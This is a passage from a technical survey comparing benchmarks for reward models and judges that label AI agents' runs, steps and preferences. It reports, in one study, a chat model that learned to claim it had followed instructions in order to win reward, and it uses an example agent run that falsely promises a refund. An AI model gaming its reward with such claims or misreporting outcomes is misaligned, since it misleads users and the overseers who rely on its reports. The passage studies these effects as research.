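Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B both mark too many steps as correct, Qwen more than Gemini. Both are least accurate on neutral steps, which they most often mislabel as correct. The researchers also read through individual mistakes and found that judges miss small factual errors in long messages and cases where an agent repeats a failed action. Judges also sometimes mark a good step as wrong by applying a rule that isn't in the task.

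On the longest quarter of trajectories in each set, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points. This suggests that credit assignment may be less reliable in long episodes, where finding the original mistake matters most.

Judges that label steps well also tend to be good at telling whether the run succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 models. This may be because both tasks depend on general ability. The judge also gives both answers in a single response, after reasoning through every step, so one misreading could make both wrong. But some models with about 57% accuracy on outcomes differ clearly on steps, so a developer can't rely on an outcome test to choose a judge of steps.

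The labels can also be used to train a judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the trajectories using reinforcement learning, with step accuracy as the reward. Its accuracy on the remaining 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%, from below the score for always answering "correct" to well above it. Some of the gain could come from learning this benchmark's labelling rules.

### Key actions on a desktop

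Computer-use agents click and type, and their reward models judge them from screenshots instead of tool outputs. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests these reward models on runs by seven agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks in programs such as a spreadsheet and an image editor. All the runs are shorter than 25 steps. The benchmark labels 272 whole runs for success (139 succeeded) and 346 single actions as good (182) or bad (164).

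Lin and colleagues call an action good if it raises the probability of success and bad if it lowers it. This is the same change in value used in the hotel calculations, so CUARewardBench is closer to a test of credit assignment than AgentProcessBench is. But the annotators estimated these probabilities by eye instead of restarting the agents to measure them, which is probably why the benchmark avoids close cases. It mostly leaves out redundant actions, because they do less harm and are harder to identify reliably. The annotators also looked for key actions, meaning good ones that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. They marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, so a judge can't label every action correctly just from how the run ended. The researchers describe several stages of quality control, but not how often two annotators agreed.

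Labeling every action "good" would be right 52.6% of the time. GLM-4.5V, the best single model in the original tests, judged 67.9% of actions correctly, compared with 82.0% of trajectories. Lin and colleagues then combined three judges and accepted a verdict only when all of them agreed. The combination's "good" verdicts were right 81.7% of the time and its "bad" verdicts 85.1%. However, the published rates imply that it gave a verdict on only about 156 of the 346 actions and identified 40 of the 164 bad ones.

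Scores have since gone up. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 77.7% for GPT-5 and 81.3% for their own method, which groups a run's actions by subgoal and scores both each action and its group. The lead over GPT-5 is about 12 actions out of 346, so it could partly be chance.

### Every step on a screen

CUAStepBench, from *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), labels every executed step as correct or not and adds a human verdict on each trajectory. It contains 5,634 step labels from 278 runs in 177 applications on phones, desktops and the web.

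To select hard cases, the benchmark's developers ran their own judge, SeekJudge, over a larger pool of runs and kept those where it was unsure whether the run had succeeded or failed. Judges therefore probably score lower on this benchmark than they would on ordinary runs.

One annotator checked every label twice. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then audited the labels and flagged 51 as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases on which they couldn't agree. An independent expert who judged all the trajectories blind matched the final outcome verdicts in 80.9% of cases, which gives a sense of how hard outcomes are to judge. There is no comparable human figure for the steps.

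Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so a judge that called every step correct would be right about 91% of the time. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring how well a judge finds the errors. Their measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the judge flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

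A judge that never flags anything finds no errors, so its F1 is 0. A judge that flags everything has 100% recall but about 9% precision, which gives an F1 of about 16.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Shang and colleagues' method, with Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge-9B, a small model trained for the task | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
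| CUAJudge, with GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| OS-Themis, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| Flags every step | 9 | 100 | 16 |

Even the best of these judges misses more than half of the errors, and about half of its flags are false alarms. Shang and colleagues present their score of 39.9 as the highest, but their comparison leaves out the score of 45.7. These results may understate what the best models can do, because the strongest judge of whole trajectories, a Codex run with GPT-5.5, has no score for judging steps.

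SeekJudge turns the run into a written timeline so that it doesn't have to read all the screenshots at once. The timeline has separate entries for what the agent clicked and what changed on the screen. The judge reads the timeline, queries individual screenshots, and then labels the steps. Without the queries, its F1 on steps falls from 45.7 to 38.7.

An experiment by Wan and colleagues helps to explain why this works. They chose 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to determine the outcome, and always included that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same run, a small judge's F1 on the trajectory verdict fell from 68 to 61. The judge became more likely to pass failed runs, and its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size did no harm, so the problem for this judge was the plausible material from the rest of the run rather than length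 itself.

### Labels made with hindsight

Annotators label finished runs, and the value of a step often becomes clear only later. In the hotel task, the agent searched for the wrong dates at step 2. That search got a 0 because the agent noticed the mistake and nothing later relied on it. In the version where the agent believed the empty result, the same search got a −1. The two runs are identical up to that point, so nobody could have known at step 2 which label was right.

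A reward model that scores each step as it happens therefore can't reach 100% accuracy on such labels. If agents notice a slip like this 70% of the time, the best it can do is score every such slip 0, which will be right in 70% of cases.

AgentProcessBench tries to exclude hindsight by judging each step on the information available at the time. But the judge sees the whole run, and one of the rules requires looking ahead, because a false statement may get 0 if nothing later relies on it and otherwise gets −1. Fan and colleagues themselves say that neutral steps are difficult to judge because their usefulness often becomes clear only later, for example from whether the agent ever uses a document it has found.

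In principle, CUARewardBench's definition needs no hindsight, because the probabilities before and after an action depend only on what has happened so far. But it includes the action's immediate result, so a blind cancellation that happened to bring a refund would count as a good action. The annotators also chose key actions from finished runs, so knowing the ending could easily have influenced which ones they noticed.

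Lin and colleagues tested judges with one prompt that cuts the run off just after the action and another that shows the complete run. The table adds GPT-5's results from Shang and colleagues:

| Judge | What it sees | Good actions recognised | Bad actions caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Up to the action | 92.3 | 61.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | Whole run | 64.8 | 86.0 | 74.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | Up to the action | 89.0 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
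| GLM-4.5V | Whole run | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | Up to the action | 71.4 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | Whole run | 89.0 | 26.8 | 59.5 |

Lin and colleagues argue that a judge that can't see the rest of the run approves actions that look reasonable at the time but turn out to be harmful. The results for GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V fit this, although both also reject many more good actions when they see the whole run. GUI-Owl-32B, a model trained to operate computers, shows the opposite pattern. With the whole-run prompt, the judge must also identify the first error and any redundant steps, which could make it stricter regardless of hindsight. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight, and overall accuracy hardly changes.

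Shang and colleagues varied the context their method used. It scored 73.7% with fixed windows of five screenshots, 75.7% with the whole run as one group, and 81.3% with groups based on subgoals. Leaving out the last stage, which revisits each group's score in light of all the others, lowered the score by only 1.6 points, equivalent to five or six actions. For this method, relating an action to its subgoal mattered more than seeing everything that followed it.

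How much hindsight a label should contain depends on how the developer will use the reward model. If it scores finished runs, for selection or for training, it can take the outcome into account. Hindsight labels suit this use, though they may mark a good decision as wrong because of bad luck. But a developer who wants to stop an agent from cancelling a non-refundable booking needs the action judged before the agent takes it. None of these three benchmarks tests that, because even the prompt that cuts the run off shows the screen after the action. Wan and colleagues list a benchmark that comes closer, OS-Critic Bench, which has labels for 738 proposed actions that no agent carried out.

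## Comparing the three formats on common ground

The best judges scored 89% on rubric criteria for coding agents, 82% on step labels and 70% on pairs of whole runs. These scores can't be used to rank the formats by reliability, because the tasks, the judges, the source of the gold labels and the score for guessing also differ. The table lists the headline figures for the benchmarks of Lù and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Fan and colleagues, and two benchmarks of agents that work on a screen. The guessing column gives the score of a judge that ignores the run and either picks at random or always gives the same answer. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

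| Benchmark | Unit and form of label | Source of gold labels | Agreement | Typical length | Guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Whole run, success or not | Human experts | 89% | – | 27 (precision) | 69.8 (April 2025) |
| RuVerBench, coding | Whole run, one criterion met or not | Two human groups | 90%, with research reports | 49,400 tokens on average | 50 (balanced accuracy) | 89.4 (June 2026) |
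| Plan-RewardBench | Two whole runs, which is better | Panel of AI judges | Kappa 0.71–0.86 between two people | 10.6 turns on average | 50 | 70.0 (April 2026) |
| ToolPRMBench | Two actions, which is better | Reference solutions and AI annotation, with an AI filter | 96% with people, on a sample | One action and its history | 50 | 78.6 (January 2026) |
| AgentProcessBench | Every step, three labels | Two human annotators | 89% | 8.5 steps on average | 63 | 81.6 (March 2026) |
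| CUARewardBench | Selected actions, good or bad | Human annotators | – | Under 25 steps | 53 | 81.3 (2026) |
| CUAStepBench | Every step, correct or not | One annotator, then an audit | – | 20 steps on average | 16 (F1) | 45.7 (2026) |

Rescaling the scores removes one of these differences. If 0 stands for guessing and 100 for a perfect score, then

rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

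The best judges score about 79 on coding criteria, 51 on steps and 40 on pairs of runs. The order stays the same, but the gap between criteria and steps grows from 8 points to 28.

A perfect score isn't a realistic target. A separate group of people matched AgentProcessBench's labels on 84% of steps, and the human groups averaged 90.5 on RuVerBench's coding criteria. The best judges come within three points of people on both. Plan-RewardBench has no comparable human score, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gap to a perfect score comes from judge errors.

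Scores also vary widely within a single format. All six general judges scored above 80% on the pairs of single function calls in FC-RewardBench, while no judge got past 70% on pairs of whole runs. A wrong number in one call is easier to spot than a needless call in a long run. The gap between two judges can also change from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3 Flash led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 2 points on pairs of runs and, with extended reasoning, by 13 points on steps.

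### Short episodes

Most of the tested runs are short. Half of those in Plan-RewardBench have nine turns or fewer. Failed customer-service runs, the longest group in AgentProcessBench, average 15.8 steps, and 28% of them have 16 or more. RuVerBench's coding runs are much longer, with up to 180 turns, but its labels don't identify steps.

Developers in 2026 also give agents tasks that last for hours. An agent that makes one tool call a minute takes 180 steps in three hours, about 21 times the average in AgentProcessBench.

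We can't assume that a judge's accuracy carries over to runs of that length. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently, and the agent's first real mistake is at step 10. The judge reaches that step without a false alarm 83% of the time (0.98⁹). At the same error rate, the figure is 14% (0.98⁹⁹) if the first mistake is at step 100.

### What the labels cost

Peng and colleagues report 500 hours and $24,500, or about 12 minutes and $10 per criterion, which includes both groups' labels and settling disagreements. Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues don't give hours or costs for their labelling, but the number of verdicts allows a rough comparison.

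In AgentProcessBench, annotators read each of 1,000 runs twice and made about 17,000 first-round verdicts, or 8.5 per reading. A pairwise preference takes two readings to produce one verdict. If reading takes up most of the time, as it probably does with long runs, step labels yield far more verdicts per hour than preferences do. With a rubric, an annotator can also check all the criteria after one reading, but somebody has to write the rubric first.

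AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-4o to check about 22,500 criteria on 3,000 answers to science questions for $14.53. That is less than a tenth of a cent per criterion, but the answers were short. At the same price per token, checking a 49,400-token coding run with a separate call for each criterion would cost about 17 cents per criterion.

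### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Studies that change the format but keep the material the same give a cleaner comparison than the table can. The studies below all use judgments of single answers, mostly from chat models, so they apply to agents only indirectly.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style distracts a judge in each format. Four open models judged answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, either by choosing the better of two or by scoring each from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to change only the tone and leave any factual errors in place.

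The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared answers, but the order flipped in only 9% when they scored answers separately. The three styles were about equally effective.

A second experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed all the rules, scores given to each answer separately tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared the two answers could also declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

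A seven-point scale is coarse, so some of this stability could come from the scores missing small differences. The rest of the experiment makes that less likely. When one answer broke a rule, separate scoring usually ranked the other one higher, even after the worse answer became more assertive. Direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of the three rules.

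Comparisons can also contradict each other. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, two Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 8% and 11% of cases. Separate scores can't contradict each other in this way, because numbers always have an order.

The judges in the main experiments were open models from 2024 or earlier that answered without reasoning first. The researchers suggest reasoning as a possible improvement. The separate scores were overall marks, so the study did not compare preferences with rubrics or step labels.

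Run A's confident promise of a refund is the kind of style that misled these judges, but evidence from agents is less clear. On Plan-RewardBench, the best scalar model, which scores each run separately, came within a point of the best judge that compared the two runs. These were different models, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the format either.

### The same verdicts counted two ways

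A judge's score can change with the format even if its verdicts stay the same. *Small Language Models as Judges* introduced PointRubric, a set of 1,042 questions with four answers each. Every question has two mandatory criteria with a weight of 3 and four quality criteria with a weight of 1. GPT-4o labelled every answer on every criterion.

To check these labels, a person judged 100 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The person and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% of criteria, by weight. The researchers then added up each set of verdicts and compared the totals for 50 pairs of answers. The same answer had the higher total under both sets in 96.0% of pairs. Agreement rose similarly for a small judge trained on GPT-4o's labels, from 87.5% on criteria to 92.4% on pairs.

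Accuracy rises because a wrong verdict affects a pair only if it changes which answer has the higher total. For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time on each of the four equally weighted hotel criteria, with independent errors. If Run B meets all four criteria and Run A meets two, the judge scores B higher about 90% of the time and gives a tie about 8% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is then about 95%, counting a tie as half.

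Run C fails only the criterion about cancelling, so it is much closer to Run B. The same judge is only 81% accurate on that pair. The pairs in the human check always had different GPT-4o scores, and each question came with one answer written to get full marks and another written to get at most 3 out of 10, so large gaps were common. This would help explain the 96%.

The study also tested Rubric-RM, a reward model that reads a rubric and chooses between two answers. It chose correctly in 51% to 67% of the cases where software could read its reply, but software couldn't read many of the replies. I don't think we can conclude much about pairwise judging from this, because the small judge had learned from GPT-4o's labels on the same kind of questions, while Rubric-RM came from outside the study and had to work with an unfamiliar setup.

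Agreement with the labels also did not determine which judge was best for training. The researchers used four judges of different sizes as rewards for the same model on science questions. Each judge was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal state of a frozen language model as input. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Size of judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Rubric score of the trained model |
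|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The model scored 0.232 before training. The largest judge agreed most closely with the labels but produced the weakest trained model. In a sample of eight groups of four attempts, it gave almost the same high reward to every attempt in a group. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so the model could learn very little from these rewards.

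Each training score comes from one run and 100 test questions, with a margin of error of about ±0.07, so the exact order could easily change. But the 8-billion-parameter judge's low score could plausibly be explained by those nearly constant rewards.

### Whether a rubric improves a preference

A judge can also read a rubric before it chooses between two answers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether this helps. They trained two chat models on 5,000 preferences to reason about a pair and pick the better answer, then added rubrics. The table gives average accuracy on four preference benchmarks:

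| Judge | No rubric | Rubric it wrote itself | Rubric from a 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0 | 52.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 75.6 | 78.4 |

Self-written rubrics made the weaker judge worse and the stronger one slightly better, while rubrics from the larger model helped both. To test how much rubric quality matters, the researchers had GPT-5 rate self-written rubrics for 300 hard pairs. Rubrics rated good raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these pairs from 61.0% to 74.7%, and those rated bad lowered it to 49.3%.

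These gains probably overstate the value of good criteria. GPT-5 rated a rubric partly by how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so pointing to the preferred answer helped a rubric count as good. The rubric writer in the C2 method is also given both answers. If the 32-billion-parameter model was too, its rubrics could have conveyed its own choice between them.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the judge to identify and ignore misleading rubrics. Together with a better-trained rubric writer, this raised Tulu3-8B to 58.3% and Qwen3-8B to 78.5%, without help from a larger model.

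Preference accuracy is a poor test of the rubric itself. Liu and Wang built ReVeR, a reward model that writes a rubric from the instruction alone and then scores each answer separately. They compared its criteria with criteria experts had written for the same prompts. They then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric gave the preferred answer a higher score.

| | Before further training | After |
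|---|---|---|
| Average preference accuracy | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Match with expert criteria, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert criteria, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |

Ties earned no reward, so the writer moved from strict yes-or-no rules to qualities scored from 0 to 100, whose scores rarely tie. General criteria, such as accuracy, replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

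Removing criteria can also leave preference accuracy almost unchanged. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted criteria from a reward model's training rubrics and retrained it, which changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. But a preference test can detect a missing criterion only if some of the test pairs depend on that criterion. A developer could delete the hotel rubric's rule about cancelling and see no change on a test set in which no agent cancels blindly.

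Preference accuracy didn't predict training results reliably either. Liu and Wang used two existing pairwise reward models to train the same chat model with GRPO:

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Chat model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3 | 51.8 |

The chat model had averaged 53.9 before training, so training with the more accurate reward model made it worse. The chat model had learned to claim that it followed the instructions, and made this claim explicitly in 56 of 541 answers, compared with 1 before training. With DPO, the same reward model raised the average to 55.5, so the effect also depended on the training method.

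ReVeR's two versions did better, averaging 56.6 and 57.4 under GRPO. Separate scoring may not explain the gain, because ReVeR also used different training data and its judge can run code. In one example, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule, and the two answers contained 16 and 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six trials, while Rubric-ARM's judge relied on reading and was wrong in all six. A pairwise judge with the same counting program would probably have chosen correctly too.

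### All three labels on the same runs

None of the benchmarks in the table has rubric verdicts, preferences and step labels for the same runs. Plan-RewardBench has both rubric scores and preferences, but the preferences come from the scores, so the two aren't independent.

AgentProcessBench would be a good starting point for a direct comparison because it already has step labels for five attempts at each of 200 tasks. The five attempts at each task form ten pairs, so researchers could add 2,000 preferences. Writing a six-criterion rubric for each task and applying it to all five attempts would add 6,000 verdicts. Different people would need to provide each kind of label, because an annotator who had just marked step 4 of Run A as wrong would be unlikely to pass that run on the cancellation criterion.

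The comparison also needs a reference that doesn't come from any of the three formats. Researchers could restart the agent many times from each point in a run and estimate its chance of success, as in the hotel calculation. With 20 restarts, the standard error is at most 0.11, which is small enough to detect the 0.65 fall in that chance when the agent cancels the booking. Telling a 0.50 chance from a 0.55 chance would take about 800 restarts at each point.

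Restarting the agent even twenty times after every step of AgentProcessBench would take about 170,000 runs, so using a sample of failed runs is more realistic. The environment must also return to exactly the same state each time, which is feasible for simulated customer-service systems but difficult for the GAIA tasks, in which agents searched the live web.

Researchers could then test which format best finds the step with the largest fall, given the same number of annotator hours. Annotators using step labels would have to pick the most damaging of the steps marked −1, and those using a rubric would have to name a step for each failed criterion. To use preferences between whole runs, researchers would have to train a reward model on the pairs and see where its step scores drop. Picking a step at random would be right about 6% of the time on a failed customer-service run of average length.

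## Does a benchmark score predict better selection among attempts?

Benchmarks measure agreement with labels, but developers care about whether a reward model helps an agent succeed. Several teams have tested this by using reward models to choose between an agent's attempts, or between its possible next actions, and counting the successes. If benchmark scores are useful, reward models with higher scores should choose better.

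### Whole attempts or single actions

Best-of-n selection works only if the agent produces at least one good attempt and the reward model finds it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), if an agent succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. A perfect selector would achieve that 97% success rate. Real reward models make mistakes, and according to the guide, these mistakes dominate beyond roughly 64 to 256 attempts, so accuracy levels off or falls.

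The effect of a reward model's accuracy is easiest to see with two attempts. The choice matters only when one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If the reward model picks the success in such pairs with probability a, the overall success rate is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a = p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

For an agent that succeeds half the time, a reward model with 70% accuracy raises the success rate to 60%, while one with 44% accuracy lowers it to 47%. If the model's accuracy is below 50%, the developer would do better to keep the first attempt.

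In step-by-step search, the agent proposes several actions at each step, the reward model scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. *Web-Shepherd* argues that web agents need this search because they can't undo some actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. A related method, beam search, keeps several unfinished runs going at once, so it needs a copy of the environment for each.

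Step-by-step search depends more on prediction than best-of-n selection does. At step 4 of the hotel task, the reward model has to score looking up the refund rule above cancelling the booking, before the result of either action is known. In best-of-n selection, it can evaluate the whole of Run A and reject it for the false promise at step 6.

### Benchmark scores beside selection results

Wang and colleagues had one agent, Qwen3-32B, make four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a later version of the function-calling benchmark. Five reward models then chose from the same attempts. Choosing at random gave an overall score of 49.3 and a perfect selector would have got 61.5, so we can express each result as a share of the possible gain:

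share of possible gain = (score with the reward model − random) / (perfect − random)

| Reward model | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | BFCL score after selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 55.1 | 48% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 54.2 | 40% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5 | 52.1 | 23% |
| RRM-32B | 66.5 | 52.4 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7 | 49.4 | 1% |

The correlation between accuracy and the final score is about 0.92. Llama-3.2-8B scores at chance on the benchmark and selects no better than chance, as the formula predicts. The order of the other four models is less certain, since their benchmark scores are within four points of one another and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

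Li, Yao and colleagues ran a similar check with eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, two of the task sets in *ToolPRMBench*. They report a strong positive correlation between benchmark accuracy and the gain from search. Reward models with less than 50% accuracy often made the results worse. In their discussion, they give no correlation coefficient and say only that they used "different models", presumably at most the 17 that the benchmark covers. They also say they didn't test search methods extensively.

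Men and colleagues report a correlation of 0.981 between accuracy on their benchmark and success in a guided search over 100 web tasks. That figure comes from five reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to almost 1. The models ranged from GPT-4o to the much smaller Phi-3.5-vision, and almost any test of general ability would probably rank such different models in a similar order. The correlation is therefore less useful than it looks to a developer choosing between two strong reward models.

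High agreement on pairs can also bring only a modest gain. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a fixed reward chose between agents' outputs on two sets of open-ended tasks. It avoided reversing the benchmark grader's order in 82% and 81% of pairs, but improved on random choice by only 1.8 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 2.4 points (1.6 to 3.2), or 26% and 39% of the possible gain. The agreement measure counts tied scores as agreement, so a reward that gave every output the same score would agree 100% of the time but be useless for selection.

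### Choosing with step labels

Fan and colleagues tested whether verdicts on steps can help to pick a run. For each GAIA research task there were eight attempts, and a judge labelled every step and predicted whether the run had succeeded. The researchers compared four rules:

- **Outcome:** take the first run that the judge predicts to be successful.
- **Number:** take the run with the most good steps.
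- **Share:** take the run with the highest proportion of good steps.
- **Two-stage:** use the predicted outcome to narrow the field, then the step labels to choose.

The results are reported only as percentages, but each one matches a whole number of successes out of 53 tasks, to within rounding. The table gives each percentage with the implied number of successes in brackets.

| Judge | Outcome | Number | Share | Two-stage |
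|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7 (20) | 41.5 (22) | 47.2 (25) | 43.4 (23) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with extended reasoning | 35.9 (19) | 45.3 (24) | 49.1 (26) | 50.9 (27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 (25) | 37.7 (20) | 45.3 (24) | 49.1 (26) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | 56.6 (30) | 50.9 (27) | 54.7 (29) | 64.2 (34) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 (30) | 49.1 (26) | 54.7 (29) | 58.5 (31) |

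These models are almost certainly the judges, although Fan and colleagues call them "generators", which would mean that they had produced the attempts. In a later table, which repeats three of the two-stage scores, the same models are labelled "step evaluators". All five models also have the same figures for majority voting (49.1%, or 26 tasks) and for a perfect selector (77.4%, or 41 tasks). If each model had produced its own attempts, each would have had its own figures.

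The best judge gained four tasks by adding step labels to the outcome rule. The margin of error on its 64.2% is about ±13 points. A paired test is more sensitive because both rules chose from the same attempts. But even if the two-stage rule gained four tasks and lost none, a sign test would give p = 0.125. The 64.2% is also the highest of twenty results in the table, so some of it is probably luck.

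More persuasively, the two-stage rule beat the outcome rule for all five judges, by one to eight tasks. However, the outcome rule is a weak baseline. It takes the first run that the judge accepts, even if the judge accepts all eight, so another way of breaking ties might have helped as much. For example, the judge could give each accepted run a probability of success, or the developer could take a majority vote among the accepted runs. Majority voting over all eight runs beat the outcome rule for three of the judges, but it needs short answers that a program can compare, which tasks such as booking a hotel don't produce.

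Choosing the attempt with the most good steps worked badly for the three stronger judges. In AgentProcessBench's GAIA runs, failed attempts averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0, so failed attempts tended to have more steps that could be labeled good. Choosing by the share of good steps corrects for length. It did better than the outcome rule for both Qwen judges and one task worse for each of the others.

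A judge's accuracy at labelling steps only partly predicted how well it selected among attempts. Across the five judges, the correlation between step accuracy on GAIA and the two-stage result is about 0.6, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 3 Flash labelled at least 73.8% of GAIA steps correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning only 60.2%, but DeepSeek picked three more successful runs.

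### Why carrying errors forward can help

The researchers repeated the two-stage test without the error-propagation rule:

| Judge | With propagation | Without | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | 64.2 | 50.9 | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 52.8 | −3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps when a judge can reliably follow the consequences of a mistake. The loss of seven tasks is stronger evidence than the changes of two and three, which are too small to support much. Without propagation, the two stronger judges also did worse than with the outcome rule alone.

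A likely reason is that propagation makes the step labels carry more information about the result. In the hotel run where the agent accepted the empty search result as correct, four of the six steps are good when judged separately, but only two are good with propagation. The lower share correctly indicates that the run is a bad one to keep, but only because propagation labels more steps negative for the same mistake. This is useful for selection, but a developer looking for the mistake itself would still have to find the first negative label.

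### Searching one action at a time

*Web-Shepherd* tested step-by-step search on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 website tasks. The agent proposed five actions at each step. The trained reward model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, which is in effect a rubric that it applies at every step. It scores each action by the average progress the action makes on the subgoals, with half credit for a subgoal in progress.

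The table compares search results with the mean reciprocal rank on the WebArena part of the benchmark, using the text-only scores. Guessing gives a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.46.

| Reward model | Benchmark rank score | Success with GPT-4o-mini as agent | Success with GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 0.34 | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 0.60 | 24.2% | 26.7% |
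| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 0.91 | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 0.98 | 34.5% | 39.4% |

The reward models rank in the same order on the benchmark as in search. The judge that ranked actions worse than guessing also hurt the weaker agent's performance the most. But GPT-4o-mini with a checklist beat guessing on the benchmark and still lowered GPT-4o's success rate by almost five points. A strong agent already chooses actions better than chance, so a reward model helps only if it chooses better than the agent does.

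The results in *Web-Shepherd* show a gain of 10.9 points over no search and a difference of 10.3 points against GPT-4o-mini with a checklist. The abstract, however, describes the 10.9 points as an improvement over using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

The large version of Web-Shepherd ranked the preferred action first at every step in 85% of the benchmark's WebArena trajectories, far above the success rates in live search. The benchmark's five candidate actions always include one from a human demonstration, but a live agent may propose five bad ones. The reward model also had trouble judging actions that only help later, and sometimes gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed.

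In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer reward model on improved pairs. They found that in an existing dataset, only 24% of pairs offered two actions of the same type on elements that were on the page. In many others, a reward model could spot the wrong action because that action named a button that didn't exist. They raised the share to 75% and report gains on WebArena-lite of 14.2% for GPT-4o and 12.8% for GPT-4o-mini, probably in percentage points. Both exceed Web-Shepherd's best gains, though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

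These gains were measured with an automatic check of the final result, and the check's errors are about as large as the gains. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 165 tasks by hand in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. In four settings with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the check had missed 9 to 14 successful tasks, or 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Web-Shepherd's best gain for GPT-4o was 13 tasks. The comparison is still roughly fair if the check misses successes equally often with and without search, but the audit didn't cover the Web-Shepherd runs.

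### Step values, outcomes and prompts

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three ways to make a reward model for agents:

- The explicit model learns the value of each state. The researchers explored each training task as a tree of possible runs, continued from many points, and used the average final reward as the target.
- The implicit model learns only from the final rewards of complete runs. Its step scores come from the same ratio of probabilities that DPO uses.
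- The prompted judge gets instructions and no training.

They trained the first two reward models on three tasks (online shopping, household chores and science experiments) and tested all three models on nine tasks. The agent was LLaMA-3-8B, and each reward model chose from five attempts. Most scores measure how much of a task the agent completed.

| | All nine tasks | ToolQuery | ToolOperation | Pddl (planning) |
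|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 52.7 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Explicit | 61.5 | 82.1 | 43.9 | 33.3 |
| Implicit | 54.7 | 81.2 | 38.8 | 26.0 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 22.9 |

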